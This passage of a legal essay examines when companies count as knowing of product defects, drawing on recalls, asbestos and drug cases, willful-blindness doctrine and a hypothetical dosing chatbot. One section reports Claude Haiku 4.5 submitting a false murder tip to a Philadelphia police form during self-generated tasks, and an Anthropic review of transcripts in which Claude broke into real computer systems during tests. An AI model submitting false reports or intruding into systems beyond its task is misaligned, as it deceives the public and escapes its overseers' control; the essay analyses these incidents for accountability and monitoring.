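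The X-car case shows that 4,000 complaints may not prove a defect. Two light collisions were enough for this recall, however, because Waymo could identify the wrong prediction behind both. The second collision was unusually informative because a different car with the same software made the same mistake with the same truck. But a developer may not need to wait for a second collision. It can replay the first car's recorded data in a simulator, and if the software repeats the mistake, the developer knows that the failure mode exists. Further field reports would then mainly help it estimate the failure rate.

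## Whose knowledge counts inside a company?

Waymo's engineers knew by October 2025 why its cars were passing stopped school buses, but its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until December. In any large company, people learn different things at different times, and most of them cannot order a recall. Courts therefore need a rule for deciding when employees' knowledge counts as the company's.

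The ordinary rule dates from 1909, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that corporations can be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", as *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, explain that for the company to be held responsible, the employee must have been acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a crime requires knowledge, at least one employee must have had all the required knowledge.

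An employee whose knowledge counts as the company's can be quite junior. If a tester at the chatbot's developer sees it recommend an overdose, the developer knows of the failure, even if the tester tells nobody. If an accountant there hears about the recommendation from a relative over dinner, the developer probably does not know, because learning such things is not part of an accountant's job. For punitive damages in California, though, a junior employee's knowledge is not enough.

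### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

A more contested rule adds together what separate employees know. Its best-known source is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount, but Bank of New England reported none of these until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

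The trial judge told the jury about the ordinary rule, then extended it by saying that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

On appeal, the bank complained that the instruction let the jury convict it merely for having a "poor communications network". The First Circuit upheld the conviction. The court reasoned that large companies divide information among their employees, so a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single person had combined that information.

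The crime also required willfulness. The judge told the jury it could find this if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues conclude that the appeal court relied on this head teller to establish the bank's intent, so the government may not have needed the collective-knowledge rule at all. But the jury had acquitted the same head teller of helping the bank to break the law, and may have convicted the bank for indifference instead.

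### Adding up innocent facts

Suppose one employee certifies to the government that a company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. In this example from Nyquist and colleagues, the company has made a false statement although nobody in it has lied. Punishing the company as a liar would hold it to a stricter standard than a person, who lies only if they realise the statement is false.

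The D.C. Circuit accepted this objection in a 2010 case under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government. It refused to let plaintiffs piece together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have been in contact. The court reasoned that this would create liability for "loose constructive knowledge" when the statute required more.

Defenders of the collective rule can reply that a company chooses how to divide its work and that it profits from the division. If knowledge counted only when one person had all of it, the companies with the worst internal communication would be the hardest to convict, and some might keep information from decision-makers on purpose. A court can also combine what employees knew without combining their guilt. In 1990, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that a bank has the combined knowledge of its employees, but that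 specific intent cannot be combined in the same way.

This reply is more persuasive when the law already requires a company to collect information and act on it. In 2015, a judge let charges stand against the gas company PG&E on the theory that its employees had collectively known of a pipeline-safety duty and disregarded it. At trial, however, the judge told jurors they could find a willful violation only if a particular employee had acted willfully. The Justice Department has since become less interested in such cases. In June 2025, the head of its Criminal Division said that foreign bribery prosecutions should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories".

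Suppose a tester at the chatbot's developer has found that questions mixing pounds and millilitres get a wrong dose a third of the time, and an analyst there has counted 300 such questions a day. If neither has seen the other's figure, nobody knows that the chatbot gives about 100 wrong doses a day. Under the ordinary rule, the developer knows of the failure mode but not the daily number of wrong doses, while under the collective rule it knows both. The tester's knowledge might be enough for a duty to report a defect. But to show that the developer consciously disregarded 100 wrong doses a day, a plaintiff would need to show that somebody knew about them.

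### GM's ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition switch out of its "run" position. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM first recalled the cars in February 2014. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis cites a news report that links the defect to more than 120 deaths.

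GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His 2014 report to GM's board describes an engineer who approved the switch in 2002, knowing that it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. By 2005, other engineers knew that cars were stalling. They classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue and did not realise that the key movement that caused it also disabled the airbags. Committees discussed several fixes, but GM adopted none that would have solved the problem.

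In 2006, a GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later investigated airbag failures had no sign that the part had changed and could not explain why newer cars did better. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who had studied a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbag failure. GM had the trooper's report in its files, but its investigators did not use it for years. An expert working for a dead driver's family compared old and new switches in 2013 and found the difference.

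Valukas also described how the problem passed from one committee to another without anyone taking responsibility for it. Employees told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody intends to carry it out. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

When GM learned of the defect depends on the rule for whose knowledge counts. Some employees knew early on that the switch could slip, and GM's airbag specialists knew how the airbags depended on it. If a court adds these facts together, GM arguably knew by 2005 that it was selling cars whose airbags could switch off on the road. The case for 2007 is stronger because the trooper's report connected these facts in a single document. But a report in a file is not actual knowledge unless somebody reads and understands it.

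Prosecutors chose a later date, about spring 2012. By then, according to the agreed facts, certain employees knew that the switch could stop airbags from inflating and was a safety defect, and nearly two years passed before the recall. In September 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle charges of wire fraud and of concealing the defect from NHTSA, and prosecutors deferred the case. The later date fits the ordinary rule, since prosecutors could point to people who understood the danger. But the criminal case therefore did not cover most of the decade in which GM had the information but had not connected it. Prosecutors said at the time that they might still charge individuals, but never did.

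### Burning dehumidifiers

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a more precise rule for other products. Under section 1115.11 of its regulations, a firm has information once that information reaches an employee who can reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The Commission normally allows five days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. If the firm needs to investigate, section 1115.14 normally allows it ten days. The firm must then report within 24 hours. Since weekends and holidays do not count, this should take little more than three weeks.

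A firm with GM's habits would do badly under these rules, because they set a deadline for combining what its employees know. Constructive knowledge is enough for civil penalties under 15 U.S.C. 2069(d), but not for a criminal conviction, which requires a knowing and willful violation.

Prosecutors had better evidence against Charley Loh and Simon Chu, the chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers from China and which they partly owned. According to the indictment, as described in Retail Consumer Products Law (2025), they received a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. Chu had the plastic tested the next month. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's time limits, the company would normally have had to report by late August because of the video alone. Prosecutors said that the men had multiple reports of the danger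 by September and kept selling the machines for at least six months before telling the Commission, according to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*. Recall notices eventually linked Gree's dehumidifiers to more than 450 reported fires.

In November 2023, a jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the Commission and of failing to give it the required information. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* describes the case as the first of its kind. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the news site MyNewsLA. In June 2025, the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Both appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Cooley (2025).

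In this case, the video and the complaints went to the people who ran the company and could have reported the fires themselves, so no one had to combine what different employees knew. In a company the size of GM, the same facts might have been split among a customer service agent, a laboratory and a lawyer, none of whom could have been convicted on this evidence.

### Information that nobody has added up

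Diamantis begins his account of corporate knowledge by imagining that someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks if you have at least five dollars. You have all the information you need, but most people do not know the answer until they add the amounts and get $4.94. He argues that the law overlooks this difference between information and knowledge. Under the ordinary rule, a company can count as knowing nothing when its information is scattered, while the collective rule risks treating all the information it holds as known.

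He proposes a sliding test with two factors. "Effort" is what it would cost the company to manage the information, and "obviousness" is how well comparable companies would perform with the same information. The lower the cost and the more obvious the conclusion, the stronger the case that the company knew it. He intends the test to give companies of every size and industry a reason to process information as thoroughly as the public interest requires, but no more.

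The chatbot's tester and analyst are an easy case. Multiplying 300 by a third takes almost no effort, and a competent rival would have combined the two figures, so the developer would count as knowing about the 100 wrong doses. If the only clues were four vague complaints in different languages and an odd result in a two-year-old test, the developer would probably not count as knowing, because connecting them might take months and most rivals would miss the pattern too.

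This is more sensible than either existing rule for deciding when a company ought to have connected its own facts. It is less clear that the result should be called knowledge, since a company could "know" something that has never occurred to anyone in it. The D.C. Circuit's complaint about loose constructive knowledge would also apply. Comparing a company with its peers has another drawback in a young industry, because if no developer reads its logs carefully, each can say that the others would have missed the problem too.

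### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders with a false tip. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

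Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. It notified them on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed the episode in a report. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases Anthropic had found as having minimal real-world impact.

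The police complaint combines two delays that the law would treat differently. For the last nine days, people at Anthropic knew about the tip, so the only question is how quickly they should have told the police. Those nine days included seven working days. A car maker has five working days to report a safety defect, but no such deadline applied to Anthropic. For the first 72 days, if no employee had seen what the model did, Anthropic had no actual knowledge under the ordinary rule. The collective rule would not change this, because it adds together what different employees know, and no employee would have known any part of it. Whether the company should have looked sooner is a question of constructive knowledge.

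NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires larger car makers to send the agency quarterly counts of the complaints, warranty claims and field reports they receive about certain parts. This rule depends less on anyone's understanding, because manufacturers must count these complaints even if nobody has decided what they mean. A similar rule for chatbots would have to specify what to count, since most conversations are not complaints.

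### What an automatic check has flagged

A developer can use software to search more transcripts than its staff could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

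Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take an employee about 77 years of full-time work. About one flag in 2.3 million pointed to one of the four incidents. A flag on a web address in the first scan therefore did not amount to Anthropic knowing of a break-in. Even if that scan had flagged the Philadelphia transcript, the flag would have shown little more than that the model might have been online.

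Other flags are much better evidence. Suppose the chatbot's developer runs a check that flags 110 replies a day as overdoses, and 100 of those flags are correct. A manager who knows how accurate the check is and sees the daily total is aware that the failure mode very probably exists, even without reading any conversations. If nobody opens the screen that shows the total, nobody has that awareness. The developer would still have constructive knowledge, because one look at the screen would have been enough, and it would almost certainly count as knowing on Diamantis's test.

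The ordinary rule works less well when software also does the reviewing. If a developer employs 50 people to read flagged conversations and one of them recognises an overdose, the developer knows of it at once. If it replaces them with a model that identifies the same overdose and records it in a database, the developer does not know until a person reads the record, because the rule covers only what people know. A court could reasonably reject that result. The First Circuit refused to treat a bank as knowing less because it had divided a job among its employees, and a developer that gives the job to software has no better claim to such treatment.

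## Can a developer avoid knowledge by not testing?

A manager who never opens the screen that counts flagged overdoses does not know the total. A developer could go further and cancel the test that would have revealed the overdoses. If ignorance were always a defence, a company could avoid liability for any crime that requires knowledge by refusing to look. Criminal courts partly prevent this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

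### A car from Tijuana

At a bar in Tijuana, a stranger offered Charles Jewell and his friend money to drive a car into the United States. According to Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, the friend was suspicious and declined. Jewell glanced over the car and agreed, thinking that if he couldn't find anything, the police wouldn't either. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana between the trunk and the rear seat.

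Jewell testified that he did not know about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew of the secret compartment and chose not to find out what was in it. The judge told jurors they could convict him of knowingly possessing marijuana if his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

In *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit approved that instruction for two reasons. The court thought deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge. It also thought that people ordinarily "know" things of which they are less than certain, and cited the *Model Penal Code*'s rule that awareness of a high probability is enough. These reasons conflict, since the first treats Jewell as ignorant but equally guilty, and the second implies that he knew.

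The doctrine has since become routine. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction, jurors may convict a defendant who was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not convict if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was only "negligent, careless, or foolish". Prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence in court. The Ninth Circuit has approved a version of the instruction in a case closer to a product defect than drugs in a car, where the defendant avoided finding out whether condominium ceilings contained asbestos.

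### A copied deep fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its own test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer it chose was made for a foreign market and carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to one of SEB's American competitors.

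The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew, or was willfully blind to the fact, that the sales infringed a patent. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead. The lower court had held that Pentalpha's deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without making "active efforts" to stay ignorant. It still upheld the verdict, since it saw no reason for Pentalpha's president to keep the copying from his own lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

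Suppose a manager at the chatbot's developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the chatbot overstates medicine doses too often, and releases it without checking. The manager may be reckless. If the manager instead thinks this is very likely and tells the testers to leave medicines out of the test, the manager is willfully blind.

Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* as a Ninth Circuit judge, dissented again, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, defends the doctrine in principle but thinks courts apply it so unreliably that they should narrow it or suspend it until researchers show that juries can apply it fairly. He also points out that courts have applied it to facts, such as what is in a package, but not to results, such as a death. The doctrine could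 therefore help prove that a developer knew its chatbot overstated doses, but probably not that the developer knowingly injured a child.

### Drug prices and a "substantial risk"

A lower level of suspicion is enough under the False Claims Act. In the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging public health programmes. The programmes often capped payments at a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains reported their full retail prices although they offered many customers discounts. They argued that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way.

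The Court unanimously held that the test was what the chains themselves had believed. The official summary of the decision describes deliberate ignorance as being aware of a "substantial risk" that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to confirm whether it is, and doesn't mention a high probability. The Act also covers reckless disregard, so plaintiffs can often win without proving that anyone avoided the truth. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* explains that a defendant who loses owes civil penalties and three times the government's losses.

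This Act applies to a developer that bills the government. Suppose the developer sells the chatbot to a federal hospital under a contract that limits dose errors. The manager thinks there is a 35% chance that the chatbot exceeds the limit, but skips the test and sends an invoice stating that the chatbot complies. A 35% chance is probably not the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires, but it is a substantial risk.

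### When is ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Courts justify the doctrine by saying that willful blindness is as culpable as knowledge, but they rarely explain why. Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, starts with an imaginary car company whose chief executive suspects that managers are doctoring emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the subject again.

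Sarch considers a person willfully ignorant if they have a sufficiently serious suspicion and deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to learn more. This definition is broader than the one in *Global-Tech*. Believing that something is 30% or 40% likely can be enough, and the threshold may depend on how much harm is at stake. The person also does not have to do anything to stay ignorant, as long as they consciously decide not to find out.

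Sarch thinks that only some people who meet this definition are as culpable as someone who knows. Their ignorance must also involve a sufficiently culpable breach of a duty to inform oneself reasonably, a condition Webster (2021) quotes from Sarch's book. Agule explains that Sarch blames the person both for taking the risk and for failing to investigate it. Both wrongs show disregard for the same legally protected interests, so the blame adds up. The total can equal the blame for acting with knowledge if investigating would have been easy and there was no good reason not to.

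The duty has limits. Simons recounts Sarch's example of a drug maker that declines to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would keep an effective drug from many others. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm. A developer could make the same argument for skipping a year-long study, but hardly for skipping 20 questions that mix pounds and millilitres, which a tester can ask in an afternoon.

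Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, replies that the duty could turn much ordinary recklessness into knowledge. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a building without being sure it is empty. Doing that without checking is never reasonable, so the arsonist always breaches the duty. The law might then have to treat the arsonist as knowing that someone was inside, unless they had thoroughly searched every room. Where a person could have checked on the spot, taking the risk is hard to separate from failing to investigate it, and Sarch seems to count the same conduct twice.

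Child's objection is a problem for applying Sarch's theory to developers, because a developer can nearly always run another test before release. Sarch can answer that the duty gives way when more testing would be too burdensome, but this helps only a developer whose release was otherwise reasonable. If releasing the chatbot was reckless, one more test would nearly always have been worth the effort, and the developer would count as knowing. The requirements in *Global-Tech* avoid most of this problem, since few reckless people both believe the fact is highly probable and take steps to avoid confirming it.

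### How specific must the suspicion be?

Jewell suspected that there were drugs in one car, but a developer's suspicions are much vaguer. Every developer thinks it highly probable that its system has some undiscovered harmful failure mode, and deliberately leaves some tests undone because testing has to stop somewhere. If that general belief were enough, even the most careful developer could be accused of willful blindness. If willful blindness instead required suspecting a particular failure at a particular rate, such as a wrong dose once in a million conversations, almost no developer would qualify, because one that could describe a failure so exactly would usually have found it already.

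Willful blindness is a poor fit for a developer's general belief that its system has undiscovered failures, because the developer already knows that it does. By not testing, the developer can only avoid learning something more specific about those failures.

*Jewell* gives some help in deciding how much narrower the suspicion must be. All the judges agreed that a smuggler who knows he is carrying a controlled substance does not have to know which one. By analogy, a developer that suspects dangerous medical advice would not have to foresee the confusion between pounds and millilitres. But most cars crossing the border contain no drugs, so Jewell suspected something unusual in his car, whereas every learned system ever released has "some harmful failure". The Eighth Circuit, in a passage the Supreme Court quoted in *Global-Tech*, referred to facts that made criminal activity "particularly likely".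 A developer's suspicion should likewise rest on something about its own product.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, similarly concludes that a developer is unlikely to be criminally liable merely because it knew of generalised risks, but might be if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. The guide compares this with the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She could not have known whom they would attack, but she knew much more than the general risk that dogs bite.

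A court might therefore ask whether the developer suspected a recognised kind of failure, such as overstated doses. Even that test is too broad for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, because the developer knows that almost every recognised kind of failure will happen to somebody.

Adding a rate makes the standard more useful. Suppose the developer's limit for release is one wrong answer per 1,000 questions about children's doses. If parents ask 10,000 such questions a day, the chatbot's 100 wrong doses are 1 in 100, ten times the limit. A manager who saw a rate like that in the previous version will think it highly probable that the new version also exceeds the limit if she knows that nobody has worked on the problem, but not if her engineers have since added a filter that worked well in trials.

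The limit could come from the developer's own release standard, which is good evidence of what it considered unacceptable. But if courts relied on nothing else, a developer could protect itself by having no standard. A regulator or an industry body could set the limit instead. Where nobody has, *SuperValu* suggests that the lack of a clear line need not be a complete excuse. The pharmacies could not rely on an ambiguous phrase if they believed that their prices were wrong. Likewise, a manager who privately thought the chatbot made far too many dose errors would have a weak defence in arguing that no one had defined "too many".

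The suspicion should also be specific enough that an engineer would know what to test. A developer that thinks only "It probably makes some dangerous mistake" has no particular test to avoid. If it thinks "It probably gets children's doses wrong more than once in 1,000 questions," it could test the system on 1,000 such questions. At a true error rate of 1 in 100, that test would show about ten errors, and almost certainly at least one. A developer that suspects this much and keeps its staff from running the test looks a lot like Pentalpha.

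### Four ways not to find out

Suppose that a manager at the developer thinks it highly probable that the chatbot exceeds the limit for children's doses. Whether the developer is willfully blind then depends on what the manager does to avoid finding out:

| Conduct | Act or omission? | Willful blindness? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a standard evaluation | Omission, unless someone cancels a planned test | Arguable |
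| Stopping after the first bad result | Act, if someone orders the testers to stop | Probably, but only about the failure rate |
| Turning off logging | Act | Yes, if the purpose is to avoid finding errors |
| Releasing before results arrive | Act, but it does not prevent anyone from learning the results | Usually not |

Whether skipping an evaluation counts as deliberately avoiding knowledge is arguable, because the Supreme Court was not entirely consistent about omissions. It demanded "active efforts", yet the evidence it found "even more telling" was that Pentalpha's president had not told his lawyer that the product was a copy. It also cited the Eighth Circuit's view that ignorance is deliberate if a person who is on notice "intentionally failed to investigate". If most developers run a test, skipping it looks more like a decision than an oversight. A developer's conduct would be closer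 to Pentalpha's if it hired outside testers and did not tell them that the last version gave overdoses.

The manager may say that the developer skipped the test to save money. According to Sarch, most courts require that a person acted in order to stay ignorant, though some suggest it is enough that the person knew their conduct would keep them ignorant. A developer that keeps postponing the test because everyone is busy might not count as willfully ignorant under either view. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) argues that criminal law lacks good tools for dealing with people who recklessly remain ignorant, and proposes a further rule to cover some of them.

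When the manager stops a test after one bad result, the developer already has actual knowledge that the failure mode exists and can be blind only to its rate. Suppose the testers planned to ask 1,000 questions and the third answer recommends an overdose. If the true rate were at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of an error in the first three answers would be about 0.3%, so the early result strengthens the manager's suspicion that the rate is above the limit. A first error on the 900th question would be much less alarming. Stopping can also be proper, since engineers often halt a test to fix a problem, and they are not avoiding knowledge if they then run the whole test on the new version.

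Turning off logs is an act, while never creating them is only an omission. But developers have honest reasons for turning logs off, such as protecting users' privacy. The timing can help show the real reason. A company that deletes medical conversations under a policy it adopted before launch is in a better position than one that adopts the policy a week after the first report of an overdose. The privacy argument is also weaker if the developer could have kept a daily count of suspected overdoses without storing the conversations.

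Releasing the chatbot a few days before the test results are due may well be reckless, but the manager is not avoiding the results, since they will arrive soon. A manager who told the testers to keep the results to themselves would be avoiding them. Sarch argues that a company should count as knowing a fact when its employees culpably keep others in the company ignorant of it. A manager then could not protect the company by withholding the fact from its executives.

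### The duty to test

A developer that never suspected a problem cannot be found willfully blind, but it can still be liable under product liability law, which requires manufacturers to test their products. The best-known statement of that duty is in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 Fifth Circuit decision. Borel worked with asbestos insulation from the 1930s to 1968 and learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, a lung disease. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

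The Fifth Circuit upheld the jury's verdict for Borel. It held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", who must follow the science and test the product. Testing must be "commensurate with the dangers involved", and the manufacturer has to show that it did enough. One witness said there were "dozens and dozens" of articles about the effects of asbestos before 1935. The evidence tended to show that none of the defendants had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers.

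Borel did not have to prove that anyone at these companies suspected a danger, let alone avoided confirming it. The duty therefore covers omissions that willful blindness does not. If a standard evaluation would have revealed the overdoses, it doesn't matter whether the chatbot's developer skipped it because it feared the results, wanted to save money or forgot. The same applies to a developer that never set up any monitoring, if a competent developer would have. A developer that releases the chatbot before the results arrive has not tested it in time for its first users.

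The developer could argue that an error in one conversation in a million is too rare to matter. The Fifth Circuit discussed an earlier case in which the manufacturer of a polio vaccine made a similar argument. The vaccine gave polio to about one person in a million, a risk the manufacturer called trifling. The court in the earlier case refused to treat the question as "purely statistical" and said that it also mattered how severe the harm was and whether a person would want to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. The manufacturer already knew of the danger, whereas the developer may have to look for it, but the court's reasoning suggests that a rare overdose can still be serious enough to require a warning.

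The duty to test does not require endless testing. By the rule of three, if the chatbot answers about 3,000 test questions about children's doses without an error, the developer can be 95% confident of meeting its limit. That is a modest effort for a product that could poison a child. The duty probably doesn't extend to the 300 million test conversations needed to show that the chatbot gives no more than one wrong dose a day. Failures that no available test would find raise the separate problem of what the developer should have known about them.

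Breaching the duty to test also has milder consequences than willful blindness, because it shows only constructive knowledge, which is not enough for punitive damages in California or for crimes that require awareness. A developer that carelessly never thought about children's doses could owe money to every family it harmed. One that suspected the problem and cancelled the test could also be prosecuted as if it had known.

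## What should a developer have known about a failure nobody had seen?

Even a careful developer can miss some failures. Suppose the chatbot passes thorough tests on children's doses. After release, a parent switches from Spanish to English halfway through a conversation. Spanish speakers often write decimals with a comma, and the chatbot reads "2,5 millilitres" as 25. The child swallows ten times the right dose. No user, researcher or rival company had reported this kind of failure before.

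The developer had no actual knowledge of the error and did not avoid finding it. That leaves only constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known, and courts have disagreed about whether a manufacturer must pay when nobody could have known about the defect.

### Asbestos before the warnings

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, and said that asbestos had damaged his lungs. The manufacturers he sued wanted to present what lawyers call state-of-the-art evidence, to show that even leading scientists could not have known at the time that the products endangered users. The trial judge excluded it, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that manufacturers sued for failing to warn may present it. The court reasoned that nobody can warn of a danger that cannot be known, and that without this defence a manufacturer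 would in effect insure everyone who used its products.

If a manufacturer's own tests contradict other scientists' findings, it might reasonably decide that no warning is needed, and so avoid liability for negligence. It would still be strictly liable for failing to warn if the scientific community knew of the danger. The chatbot's developer therefore could not use its own test, which found no error, as a defence to strict liability if researchers had already documented the error.

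In California, the defence may also be unavailable against a claim that a product has a design defect because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Justice Broussard, concurring, thought that what scientists knew might be irrelevant to such a claim, and cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from a tampon. The majority left the point open. A parent could argue that ordinary users expect a chatbot not to multiply a dose by ten, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the mistake.

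The New Jersey Supreme Court had gone further in an earlier asbestos case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). The manufacturers said that doctors did not recognise the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. The court assumed this was true and still rejected the defence. It treated the manufacturers as if they had known of the danger, so the only issue was whether the product was reasonably safe without a warning.

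The court admitted that this imputed knowledge was a "legal fiction", meaning that the manufacturers' knowledge did not matter. A developer that lost on this basis would owe compensation, but the judgment could not support punitive damages because it would not show that anyone there had known about the failure.

The New Jersey Supreme Court thought that manufacturers and their customers should bear the cost of injuries, rather than the victims. It also feared that trials would turn into speculation by historians of science about what someone could have discovered in a given year. Its best argument, when applied to learned systems, is that an industry's spending on safety research partly determines what can be known. If no developer looks for new failures, each can say that nobody could have found them.

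The ruling has had limited influence. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court, the New Jersey Supreme Court, required drug makers to warn only of dangers they knew of or should have known of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". It still treats manufacturers as having known of the danger in asbestos cases, as it did in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020). But in 1991 the California Supreme Court found that only a small minority of states imposed liability for unknowable dangers. In most of the United States, a developer would probably not have to warn of a failure that nobody could have known about.

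### A burning rat

Whether a failure was unknowable depends on how specifically a court describes it. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a small room with a gas heater that had an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, setting off an explosion of petrol fumes that killed him. The Mississippi Supreme Court held the employer liable, even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because it was foreseeable that petrol fumes near a flame might explode.

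Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. But the kind of harm can't be described too broadly. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil fouled a wharf and later caught fire. The Privy Council, then a court of appeal for Australia, accepted that the defendants could have foreseen the fouling but not that the oil would burn on water, so they did not have to pay for the fire damage.

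Whether the chatbot's failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically a court describes it. Every developer foresees a chatbot "giving a harmful answer", but nobody foresaw this one "misreading a decimal comma after a change of language". "Overstating a child's dose" is a sensible level in between, and nurses and pharmacists have long known that a misplaced decimal point can cause a tenfold overdose.

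This level also makes sense because the same precautions work against many causes. A filter that compares each dose with a medical reference could catch an overdose whether the chatbot had misread a comma or mistaken pounds for kilograms. A warning to check doses with a pharmacist would also help in both cases. The developer did not need to know about the comma to take either precaution. The developer has a better excuse if the only effective precaution was to train the chatbot on conversations that switch between Spanish and English, because nobody had a reason to think of that.

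### Gray teeth

A danger may be new to a manufacturer but already described in print. Carol Ann Feldman was born in 1960, and her father, a doctor, gave her Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, several times before the end of 1963. Her teeth turned gray. The drug's maker, Lederle, said it had not known of this side effect when it issued its product literature.

According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion, a 1956 article reported that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses, 40 of whom had dark stains on their teeth. Feldman's expert said that Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the early reports on patients involved unusually high doses, and that only controlled studies could settle whether Declomycin itself stained permanent teeth,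 which would take about two and a half years to come through.

Most of the evidence also concerned other tetracyclines. In early 1963, the Food and Drug Administration approved a warning for those drugs but not for Declomycin, because it had almost no clinical evidence on Declomycin. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about Declomycin that year, and the company added the warning in December. The jury found for Lederle, but the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

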